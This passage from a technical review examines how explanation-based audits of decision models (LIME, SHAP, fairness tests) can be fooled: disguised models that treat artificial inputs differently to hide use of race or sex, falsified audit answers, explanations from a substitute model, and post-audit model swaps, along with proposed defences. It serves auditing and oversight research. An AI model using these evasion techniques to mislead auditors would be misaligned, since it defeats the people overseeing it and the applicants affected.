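In the LIME tests, the disguised models matched the original decisions every time. In the SHAP tests, the disguise changed the decision for a quarter of the communities. It also worked less well against SHAP when the models used two irrelevant features instead of one, displacing race in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's scores adding up to a fixed total, which tends to spread over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

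They say in their introduction that the explanations flagged the sensitive feature in none of the test cases, but race still ranked first in the SHAP explanations for 16% of COMPAS defendants. If an auditor explained 20 randomly chosen decisions, there is about a 97% chance that race would rank first in at least one. An auditor who investigated even one such case would probably catch this model, though not the one for Communities and Crime.

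Adjusting the explainer's settings does little to prevent this deception. When Slack and colleagues changed the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of reference points in SHAP, the disguises worked just as well. A reference of all zeros made the disguise against SHAP more effective. The disguises' success depended on how accurately the disguised model could tell artificial inputs from real ones. Researchers have also manipulated gradient explanations. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes one example, 2019 work by Heo and colleagues on neural networks.

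### More realistic artificial inputs

One defence is to make artificial inputs harder to recognize. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) replaces the usual perturbations in LIME and SHAP with inputs from generators fitted to the training data. It also lets the disguised models learn from the same generators, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

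The better generators made LIME considerably harder to mislead on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that data set are shares of one population and must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe the generators failed to reproduce these strict relationships, while the disguised models learned them. SHAP remained easier to mislead than LIME, possibly because it still combines generated values with the applicant's own. One generator made LIME less reliable.

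An auditor needs data like the developer's to train a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to require access to the training data of sensitive models. Realistic inputs also changed LIME's explanations of undisguised models considerably, though they changed SHAP's only slightly. An auditor who switches LIME to realistic inputs therefore can't easily compare new results with old ones.

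An auditor who knows the field can write down rules that real inputs must obey. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that detect attacks in network traffic. For example, a connection can't have a negative duration, and its average packet size can't exceed its maximum. The paper adapts four explainers, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to follow such rules to varying degrees.

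In six of the 12 combinations of model and data set, standard LIME had returned the same top features in every run. When LIME used inputs that obeyed the rules, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. The original stability may have depended on impossible inputs, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed the sampling method, so they can't separate the two effects. They did not test the explainers on models built to mislead them. Such models could still exploit inputs that obey every rule but never occur.

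### Shapley values that respect correlations

In theory, conditional SHAP evaluates a model only on inputs that follow the data distribution. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Marginal SHAP's score for sex fell to zero in the retrained version, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both versions.

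The near-zero marginal score for sex could be correct, because it covers only the recorded value, and the retrained model may have learned to get much the same information from other features. Frye and colleagues, however, present the score as a failure to detect bias.

Conditional SHAP has often been too slow or too inaccurate to use. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one sampling method takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as most alternatives. One shortcut is to average the model's outputs over real cases that match the known features exactly. But if each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, any one of them matches only that applicant, so $v(S)=f(x)$ for every subset except the empty one. All the features then get the same score, however the model uses them.

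Conditional Shapley values have since become faster to compute for small tables. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets that can make predictions on a new table without retraining. TabPFN was usually the most accurate method they tested, and when it wasn't, it came close to the best in a fraction of the time. An exact calculation still has to cover every subset of features, so they used only data sets with few features.

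Even with perfect estimates, conditional SHAP can give a feature that the model ignores more credit than the one it uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* tested a model that simply returns feature 1, on data where feature 2 had a correlation of $\rho=0.85$ with it. The exact conditional scores are

$$\phi_1=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{\rho x_2}{2}$$

The unused feature gets the larger score whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$. For jointly normal features, the probability of this is $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, or 32% at this correlation. In the experiment, it happened in a little over 30% of cases.

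Yeh and colleagues also show that a developer can manipulate conditional scores by changing how a model behaves where data are sparse. Real data usually thin out gradually. For example, if an applicant has an unusual income, similar cases will also be unusual, and the model's behaviour on them may have almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

In Slack and colleagues' experiments, disguises designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, and those designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor might therefore use both. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combined them by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

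They tested this on COMPAS with disguised models that varied in how well they recognized artificial inputs, as measured by the F1 score. A detector scores 1 if it catches every artificial input and raises no false alarms. The accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. Plain SHAP started to fail at an F1 score of about 0.5, while LIME failed abruptly above 0.75.

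The gain is modest because a capable developer can exceed that level. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the COMPAS attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, and the disguised models distinguished real inputs from artificial ones with a balanced accuracy of 99% for LIME and 82% for SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues also used disguises designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that they didn't test one designed for the combination. Their results therefore don't show how well SHLIME would hold up against a developer who knew about it.

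Multiplying the explainers' scores is also a poor way to raise an alarm. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the disguise changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0.0. The product would then be zero even if SHAP had correctly given race a high score. Investigating whenever *either* explainer gives the sensitive feature a high score would be safer, but it would cause more false alarms because explainers often disagree about undisguised models too.

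### Testing the model's behaviour directly

An auditor can also check whether the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the model's output on each input with its outputs on the most similar real cases. If these outputs differ much more often for artificial inputs than for real ones, the model may be disguised. The auditor needs only a set of real cases and permission to query the model.

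They tried this on the same three data sets, with three honest models and five disguised ones for each explainer. The test separated the two groups perfectly, but only narrowly for LIME, where the highest score of an honest model was 0.11 and the lowest score of a disguised one was 0.12. For SHAP, those scores were 0.00 and 0.12. An auditor would have to choose a threshold before knowing which models were honest, and with LIME almost any choice could have misclassified a model.

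The margin is narrow partly because undisguised models also behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. The disguised models were also easy test cases, because each switched between two unrelated rules. A model that gave sex only a little weight in real decisions would produce a smaller contrast, but Carmichael and Scheirer did not test one. They also used their method to remove suspicious inputs before computing the explanations, which made race visible again on COMPAS.

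An auditor doesn't need an explainer to catch models as extreme as these. Slack and colleagues' original models gave one group every favourable decision and the other none, so comparing outcomes by group would expose them. Disguising the models would hardly hide this difference. On COMPAS, the model disguised for SHAP changed 9% of the original model's decisions. If those changes fell evenly on both groups, it would still label 91% of African-American defendants high-risk and only 9% of the others.

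Outcome tests use real cases, so a model's behaviour on artificial inputs can't distort them. But they measure the gap between groups, not its cause. A lender's model that relies only on income could produce a large gap between men and women, while one that uses sex directly could produce a small gap if other features offset the effect of sex. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider that recognizes the test can also change its answers to pass, most easily when one group is small.

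### On the data or off it

The defences face a dilemma, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues state as a theorem. Let $V$ be the set of inputs that an explainer $E$ may use. If two models give the same outputs on $V$, and the explainer uses no other inputs, it must explain both models the same way:

$$f(z)=g(z)\ \text{ for all } z\in V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(f,x)=E(g,x)$$

The proof compares the explainer's runs on the two models step by step, using the same random choices for both. The first query is the same in both runs and the models return the same output, so the next query is also the same. This holds for every later query, so the explanations match. The theorem also covers explainers that use gradients, provided that the models' gradients agree on $V$.

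If $V$ contains only real inputs, the theorem applies to the two models that each use a different one of two features that are always equal. An explainer can tell these models apart only by using inputs that don't occur in the data, and a developer can change a model's outputs on those inputs without changing any real decision. More computation or a better generator of artificial inputs can't solve this problem.

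A model that can mislead these explainers is especially awkward for a supervisor who wants proof that the model ignores sex. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model that depends on a feature even though the feature's marginal SHAP score is zero for every real input. They proved that the score is a reliable test if the auditor also computes it for artificial inputs that combine the features' values in every possible way. A feature scores zero on all of these inputs if and only if the model doesn't use it on any of them. In practice, the auditor creates artificial inputs by shuffling each column of the data separately, then runs Kernel SHAP.

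Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the result to average scores that are small but not zero. Such scores can mislead when a model is disguised. Suppose a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it uses race only on inputs that look real, which make up 1% of the shuffled data. Its average absolute score for race is then at most 0.02, even if race decides every real case. That score is accurate for the shuffled data, where race matters little, but the supervisor wants to know how much race matters for real applicants.

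*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. In the simplest case, it computes marginal SHAP but ignores inputs outside a region $\mathcal Z$ around the data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

In the experiment with a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4% of cases, and marginal SHAP never did. After the model was changed only on inputs far from the data, marginal SHAP ranked that feature first in more than half of cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%. A larger region brings ManifoldShap closer to marginal SHAP and makes it easier to mislead, while a smaller one makes the scores depend more on correlations between features.

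ManifoldShap also ranked race first in most cases for disguised models on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, but the test was easier than a real audit. It used the same region to define where the disguise began and which inputs the explainer ignored. A real auditor wouldn't know which region the developer had chosen.

People's preferences may lead auditors to choose the riskier methods. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a version of SHAP that draws every missing feature independently. This version produces even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP.

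The dilemma is complete only when two features are interchangeable on real data. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of applicants are above average on one and below average on the other. If one model approves applicants who are above average on the first feature and another approves those who are above average on the second, the two models make opposite decisions for all these people. An auditor can see from these cases which feature a model's decisions follow, without using artificial inputs. At a correlation of 0.99 the share falls to 4.5%, and when the features are always equal there are no such applicants.

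## What an outside auditor can verify when the company controls the model

An auditor who tests a model on real applicants still depends on the lender for the results. The lender answers the auditor's queries, supplies the explanations and decides which model to deploy after the audit. It can mislead the auditor at each of these steps, even if nothing in the model is designed to disguise its behavior.

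*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then found fewer scams there, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

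### An explanation from a model that decides nothing

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compared a remote model to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for an illegal reason and tells them a legal one. Suppose a lender's model $C$ rejects an applicant because of her sex. Solely to produce an explanation, the lender can build a second model, $C'$, that ignores sex but also rejects her. It can then run an accurate explainer on $C'$ and send her the result, which doesn't reveal that $C$ used her sex.

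A suitable $C'$ always exists. The simplest one rejects this applicant and approves everybody else. There are many less suspicious choices. For any model that ignores sex, either that model or the one that reverses all its decisions will reject her, so half of all possible models that ignore sex are consistent with her letter. An honest lender that really used $C'$ would have sent the same letter, so a single decision with a single explanation can't show which model produced it, even with a better explainer.

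An auditor can learn more by comparing several decisions. If two applications differ only in sex and get different decisions, the model uses sex, regardless of the explanations the company gives. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and swapped sensitive features between applicants. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex/personal status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex/personal status changed 0.27%.

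If a share $p$ of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. To get this below 1%, an auditor would need 107 pairs for the four features together and 1,704 for sex and personal status. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% they state. A regulator could test that many pairs, but a single applicant could not. The lender might also recognize the swapped applications as artificial or limit how many queries it accepts. A model that infers sex from other features produces no incoherent pairs, so this test would not detect it.

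### Explanations that save queries

If the company answers truthfully, some explanations can replace hundreds of such pairs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether changing a given feature can ever change a decision. The most useful explanation was the counterfactual, which is the closest input that would get the opposite decision. For a linear model that approves when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive, the closest point on the boundary is $x'$, where

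$$x'-x=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If sex doesn't change, its weight is zero, so one query shows whether the model uses sex. This only works if the counterfactual can take any value, including a sex of 0.3. A lender that offers only realistic counterfactuals might always suggest a higher income, even if its model gives sex a small weight. An honest marginal SHAP score for sex in a linear model would also show whether the model uses it in one query, because the score is zero only if the weight is zero or the applicant's value equals the reference average.

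Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor describes a region of inputs that get the same decision as the applicant. In the worst case anchors save no queries, but on census data typical anchors more than halved the number needed. For a decision tree, the explanation can be the applicant's path through the tree. On a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit card defaults, an auditor who saw these paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex, compared with 905 when testing random pairs.

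The savings from using anchors can disappear if the company might lie. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. An auditor testing random pairs needs only about $1/\Delta$ of them to find a feature that changes a share $\Delta$ of decisions. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test pairs directly, instead of using and verifying anchors, if they expect the company to lie.

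Applicants could also pool their letters to check the explanations against each other. A LIME explanation implies a simple rule that should predict the decisions of similar applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the number of cases this check requires grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each rule covers. If a rule covers one person in 100,000, even a large group of applicants may include nobody else to test it on.

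In the most extreme example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions. A linear explanation that is wrong about less than a sixth of the cases it covers can cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Real loan data don't have this shape, so the figure shows how small coverage can become in high dimensions but doesn't estimate coverage for lenders. The analysis also excludes SHAP, which does not define a region where its scores should predict other decisions.

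### False answers that pass a fairness test

An auditor can ignore explanations and compare approval rates between groups, but the company can falsify the model's answers too. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, each false answer changes one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* points out that two false answers are thus enough to hide a gap one point over the permitted limit.

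In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that an auditor with only one access channel can't detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold. The company knows the queries and the test, so it can choose any set of answers that passes. A company with a fair model could have given the same answers honestly. Sending more queries through the same channel doesn't change this.

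The proof assumes that the auditor has no independent evidence of what the answers should be. A labelled data set could provide such evidence, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that the company must not know what the data set contains. If the company knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept as honest, it can choose one that also looks fair, provided such a set exists.

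### Changing the model after the audit

Truthful answers describe only the model that gave them. A lender may later get a different model by retraining with a new seed, or it may deliberately replace a fair model with an unfair one. Manipulation-proof auditing, which Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022, tries to limit how much fairness can change after the audit. The auditor can repeat the old queries, so the company has to keep those answers the same. The framework requires the audit to measure unfairness accurately and to ensure that any model giving the same answers would be about as fair as the audited one.

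Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated how much freedom this leaves a company whose model class can produce any pattern of decisions. If the auditor has queried shares $q_0$ and $q_1$ of the two groups, the difference between their approval rates can still vary over a range of width

$$2-q_0-q_1$$

The difference lies between −1 and 1, and auditing 10% of each group narrows that range only from 2 to 1.8. In a model class this flexible, one person's decision gives no information about anyone else's, so the range depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which people. No query strategy can therefore beat random sampling. Random sampling still measures the difference well in the current model, but it barely limits what the difference could be in the next one.

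Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, derived a minimum for how much the gap can grow after an audit of $B$ people. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the existing gap, and let $s_{\max}$ be the size of the larger group. The gap can then grow by at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}$$

Like Godinot and colleagues, they assume that the company can deploy any model that matches the audited answers, and they consider a single audit with no later monitoring. Their formula also favours the auditor, because they assume the audit covers the people whose decisions the company would most like to change.

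Their example has two groups of six people. The model approves four people in the first group and two in the second, so the gap is 1/3. The company can widen it by approving the two rejected people in the first group or rejecting the two approved people in the second, so $N=4$. If the auditor checks two of these four decisions, the company can still change the other two, which widens the gap by $(4-2)/6=1/3$, to 2/3.

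Verma and colleagues say that their bound is exact when the groups are the same size, but it doesn't account for a company that reverses the gap instead of widening it. Suppose the auditor checks all four people in $N$, so the formula allows no growth in the gap. The company can still reject the four approved people in the first group and approve the four rejected people in the second. The second group then gets every approval and the first gets none, so the gap is 1. An auditor who knows about this strategy has to divide the checks between preventing a wider gap and preventing a reversed one.

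| People audited | Largest later gap by the formula | Largest later gap if reversal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last column assumes that the auditor divides the checks in the best possible way. Even then, the auditor must check eight of the 12 people to rule out any increase, twice as many as the formula implies. If a lender had thousands of applicants and complete freedom over its model, an audit of a few hundred would hardly restrict it.

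Real models have less freedom than a completely flexible one. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap could barely grow once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. Godinot and colleagues found that linear models left little room for manipulation on their two larger data sets, while flexible tree models left much more on census data. A supervisor could therefore make an audit more binding by requiring a simple type of model. But the supervisor would have to verify that the lender uses that type, because an auditor who doesn't know the type faces the same limits as with a completely flexible model.

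### A second source of decisions

To detect false answers, an auditor needs decisions that the company didn't prepare for the audit. A lender's supervisor could collect the decision letters that real applicants received and compare them with the decisions the lender reports for the same applications. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the two sources don't have to match exactly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would differ for an honest company.

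In one simulation, a company's model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% that the audit required. The company falsified its answers to the auditor by changing negative predictions for women to positive ones, and passed once it had changed 32% of them. The auditor compared these answers with the public version of the service, which showed people's first names but not their sex. Guessing sex from the last letter of the name was right 94.2% of the time.

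An honest company would therefore produce mismatches in 5.8% of comparisons, or about 7 out of 127. If 32% of the answers were false, the expected share would be

$$0.32\times0.942+0.68\times0.058\approx0.34$$

or about 43 out of 127. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 comparisons, from a total budget of 750 queries, detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Their own formula gives more than 99% for these figures. It treats 32% of all the compared answers as false, although the company changed only women's negative predictions, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

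They also report that about 340 comparisons make detection certain. But using so much of the budget on comparisons raised the margin of error for the fairness ratio to 57 percentage points, too wide to test an 80% threshold. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between measuring fairness precisely and detecting lies reliably.

The company must have no part in estimating the normal mismatch rate. If it could persuade the auditor that honest answers differ 34% of the time, its false answers would look like ordinary noise. It must also be unable to recognize the auditor in the second source. If the supervisor keeps collecting letters after the audit, the comparison can reveal a later change of model, provided the change affects enough of the collected decisions.

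Hiding the audit queries makes a small number of independently known decisions more useful. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes that the company first label a large set of cases and that the auditor then retrieve some of the labels with a cryptographic method that conceals which ones. A company that knows the 400 audited cases can falsify exactly two answers. If it doesn't know them, it has to falsify more to allow for an unlucky sample.

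Suppose approval rates are near 50% and the auditor draws 200 people from each group. The measured gap has a standard error of 0.05. To be 95% sure of hiding an excess gap of 0.01, the company must reduce the measured gap by about 0.09. That takes about 18 false answers among the 400, rather than the two that would offset the excess alone. If the auditor independently knows the correct answers for 20 of the 400 cases, this increase raises the chance of catching at least one false answer from about 10% to 61%.

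### Proving which model produced an explanation

A second source can expose false decisions, but it doesn't show whether an explanation came from the model that made the decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with cryptography. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights, before it receives any applications. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but if the lender later switches to other weights, they won't match the code.

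With each decision, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the applicant verify, without seeing the model's weights, that the decision and its LIME explanation came from the weights the lender committed to. The lender and the applicant each contribute to the random number that determines LIME's perturbed inputs, so the lender can't select convenient ones. The lender must also fix LIME's settings in advance. To save computation, the proof only checks that the reported solution to LIME's regression is close enough to the best one, rather than repeating the regression.

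This prevents the substitution that Le Merrer and Trédan described, because the lender can't invent a new $C'$ for each applicant. It also reveals if the lender changes the model after the audit, as long as every later decision comes with a proof tied to the audited commitment.

On networks with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof for standard LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At that speed, one such server would need about ten days to produce proofs for 10,000 applications. Many lenders could afford this, but the tests don't show that the method would work for much larger models. Converting the weights to a form the proof system could handle also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

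The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but LIME relies on off-data inputs. If the lender commits to a model disguised like those of Slack and colleagues, its explanations can be misleading even though every proof is valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a cryptographic proof of training. This would show that the lender followed its declared training procedure, but somebody would still have to check the procedure for anything that rewards misleading explanations.

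### Access to weights and training data

Auditors who can only send queries have black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system. Black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice only if the queries reach the deployed system and the company returns its outputs unchanged, so the paper goes too far when it states the guarantee without these conditions.

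*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of access besides black-box access. White-box access includes the weights, internal activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access includes training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor may get one without the other, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

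With the weights, the lender's supervisor no longer has to trust the lender's answers or explanations. The supervisor can run any explainer on any input, without a query limit and without the lender knowing which cases matter. The supervisor can also find a disguise directly in the weights, such as a separate rule for artificial inputs in a small model. But the supervisor still has to confirm that the lender is using these weights, either through a commitment or by comparing the model's outputs with real applicants' letters. If the model is deterministic and the supervisor has each applicant's exact inputs, a single unexplained mismatch shows that something has changed.

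With the training data, the supervisor can fit a generator of realistic inputs, estimate conditional SHAP scores, or look for features that stand in for sex. With the training code as well, the supervisor can retrain the model many times and check whether other equally accurate versions use sex, which is the evidence required for claim 3. The code may also show whether the lender trained the model to influence an explainer.

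With full access, a supervisor can even distinguish between two models that agree on every real applicant. If sex always equals another feature in the data, the weights of a linear model still show which of the two it uses. But in a large neural network, sex may enter thousands of calculations whose effects partly cancel out, so the supervisor can have every weight and still not know how the network reaches its decisions.

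## Whether attributions reveal a model that is right for the wrong reason

A supervisor who has the lender's model weights, data and full cooperation can compute attributions for the deployed model without worrying about deception or retraining. The supervisor still has to work out from the scores how the model will behave, and a model can be accurate for a reason that won't last. Suppose past loans from one branch rarely defaulted because its manager turned risky customers away in person. A model trained on those loans may learn to favour the branch and keep favouring it after the manager retires. The branch is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that won't hold when the model is used. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

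### Opposite behaviour, same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models, a large group of explainers can do no better than guessing at how the output changes when one feature changes a little. An auditor needs to know how the output changes to decide whether a suspected spurious feature affects it at all. A rejected applicant needs the same information for recourse, to learn whether raising or lowering a feature would get a better result.

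The group consists of explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of each feature depends only on that feature's own function. For such a model, the two properties together fix every score:

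$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because it can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model does not use. With a single feature, the two versions of SHAP are the same.

Suppose the lender's model $f$ scores applicants by income alone. Income is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the reference incomes are spread evenly over that range. The applicant's income is 0, so the SHAP score for income is $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$ over the reference incomes.

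| Model | Output near the applicant | SHAP score for income |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | Rises with income | 0 |
| $f(x)=-x$ | Falls with income | 0 |
| $f(x)=0$ within 0.2 of the applicant, falling by 3.125 per unit beyond that on both sides | Does not change | 1 |

The first two models respond to a pay rise in opposite ways, yet income scores zero in both. In the third, income scores high although a small change in it would not affect the output. The score depends on the model's outputs for people with very different incomes, which may not show how the model behaves at incomes close to the applicant's. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because it compares the applicant with a reference input that may be very different.

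Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor wants to decide whether the output rises or falls with income near the applicant, and has a rule that turns the scores into a decision. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any model that rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any model that falls. An auditor who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can do better:

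$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The main step of the proof shows that a model can have any score, whatever its behaviour near the applicant, because one can adjust its outputs farther from the applicant to produce that score. Some rising model and some falling model therefore have the same scores. If the rule answers "falls" with probability $t$ for those scores, it does so for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-t$ and its sensitivity at most $t$.

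The proof requires a model class that contains these adjusted models, as moderately sized neural networks do. It also requires a feature with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover sex recorded as one of two categories. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate their result with a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem fits this example poorly because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. A value close to zero could still be misleading there if the criteria interact, but the theorem doesn't prove that this happens.

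The scores can be correct even where the theorem applies. Each score in the table correctly gives the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. A rejection letter could use the score to explain how the applicant compared with others, but not to advise the applicant on what to change. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which all the usual methods recover the effect of a change. It also concerns the worst case in a class of models, which ordinary training might rarely produce.

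### Ordinary models and small changes

To see whether the problem extends beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x=1$, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models, provided that the average of $X^n$ in the reference data lies between 0.5 and 1. This result requires a further condition, such as a reference average of zero. With $n=2$ and reference values split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ for 31% of models. If every reference value is 0.8, they differ for only 2%, because a reference close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope.

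They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores predicted the changes in output little better than guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The image results are less relevant to audits because the tests changed single pixels, while an auditor would usually ask about something larger, such as a watermark.

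A gradient can answer the question reliably if the change is small enough, since it measures the slope at the input itself. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs and looking at the outputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. If it differs from its original value by $\varepsilon$ at some point in a range of width $\delta$, it must also differ, by a smaller amount, over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide around that point. The chance that at least one of $n$ random queries finds a difference is then

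$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a difference of 0.01, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference occurs at the edge of the range, half the stretch lies outside, and the auditor needs 11 queries for a 90% chance. The test never flags a model whose output doesn't change.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. An auditor also needs a value for $L$, which is hard to establish for a neural network. But often the auditor can name the change that matters and needs only one pair of queries per case, as with Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs.

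### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

An auditor may not know what to change. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case with models in which they had planted faults. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To create the faults, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

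They then confirmed by direct intervention that each model relied on its artefact. They took images that lacked the artefact and that the model didn't assign to the affected class, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to that class. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class.

They tested three families of explanation. The first was feature attribution, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative signals. The second was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. They scored how similar two attribution maps looked, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.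 The table gives the range over the four attribution methods and three tasks.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on an image with the artefact, and a map marking only the artefact | 0.47 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Spurious and clean models, both on images with the artefact | 0.45 to 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.73 |
| Spurious and clean models, both on images without it | 0.32 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.71 |

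The attributions generally highlighted the tag when a model relied on it and the image contained it, but they mostly missed the blur. The low scores for blur may partly reflect the measure, because a map that marks a few background points looks unlike one that marks the whole background. The second row shows the risk of false alarms. Clean models' maps were fairly similar to those of spurious models and also resembled the map marking only the tag, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81. Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting a tag that the model used, but it was generally also the most likely to highlight one that the model didn't use.

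TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with no false positives. It was poor at detecting the blur even when they tested for it, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not indicate a problem. The training-image rankings contained more images with the artefact when the model was spurious, but only if the test image also contained it.

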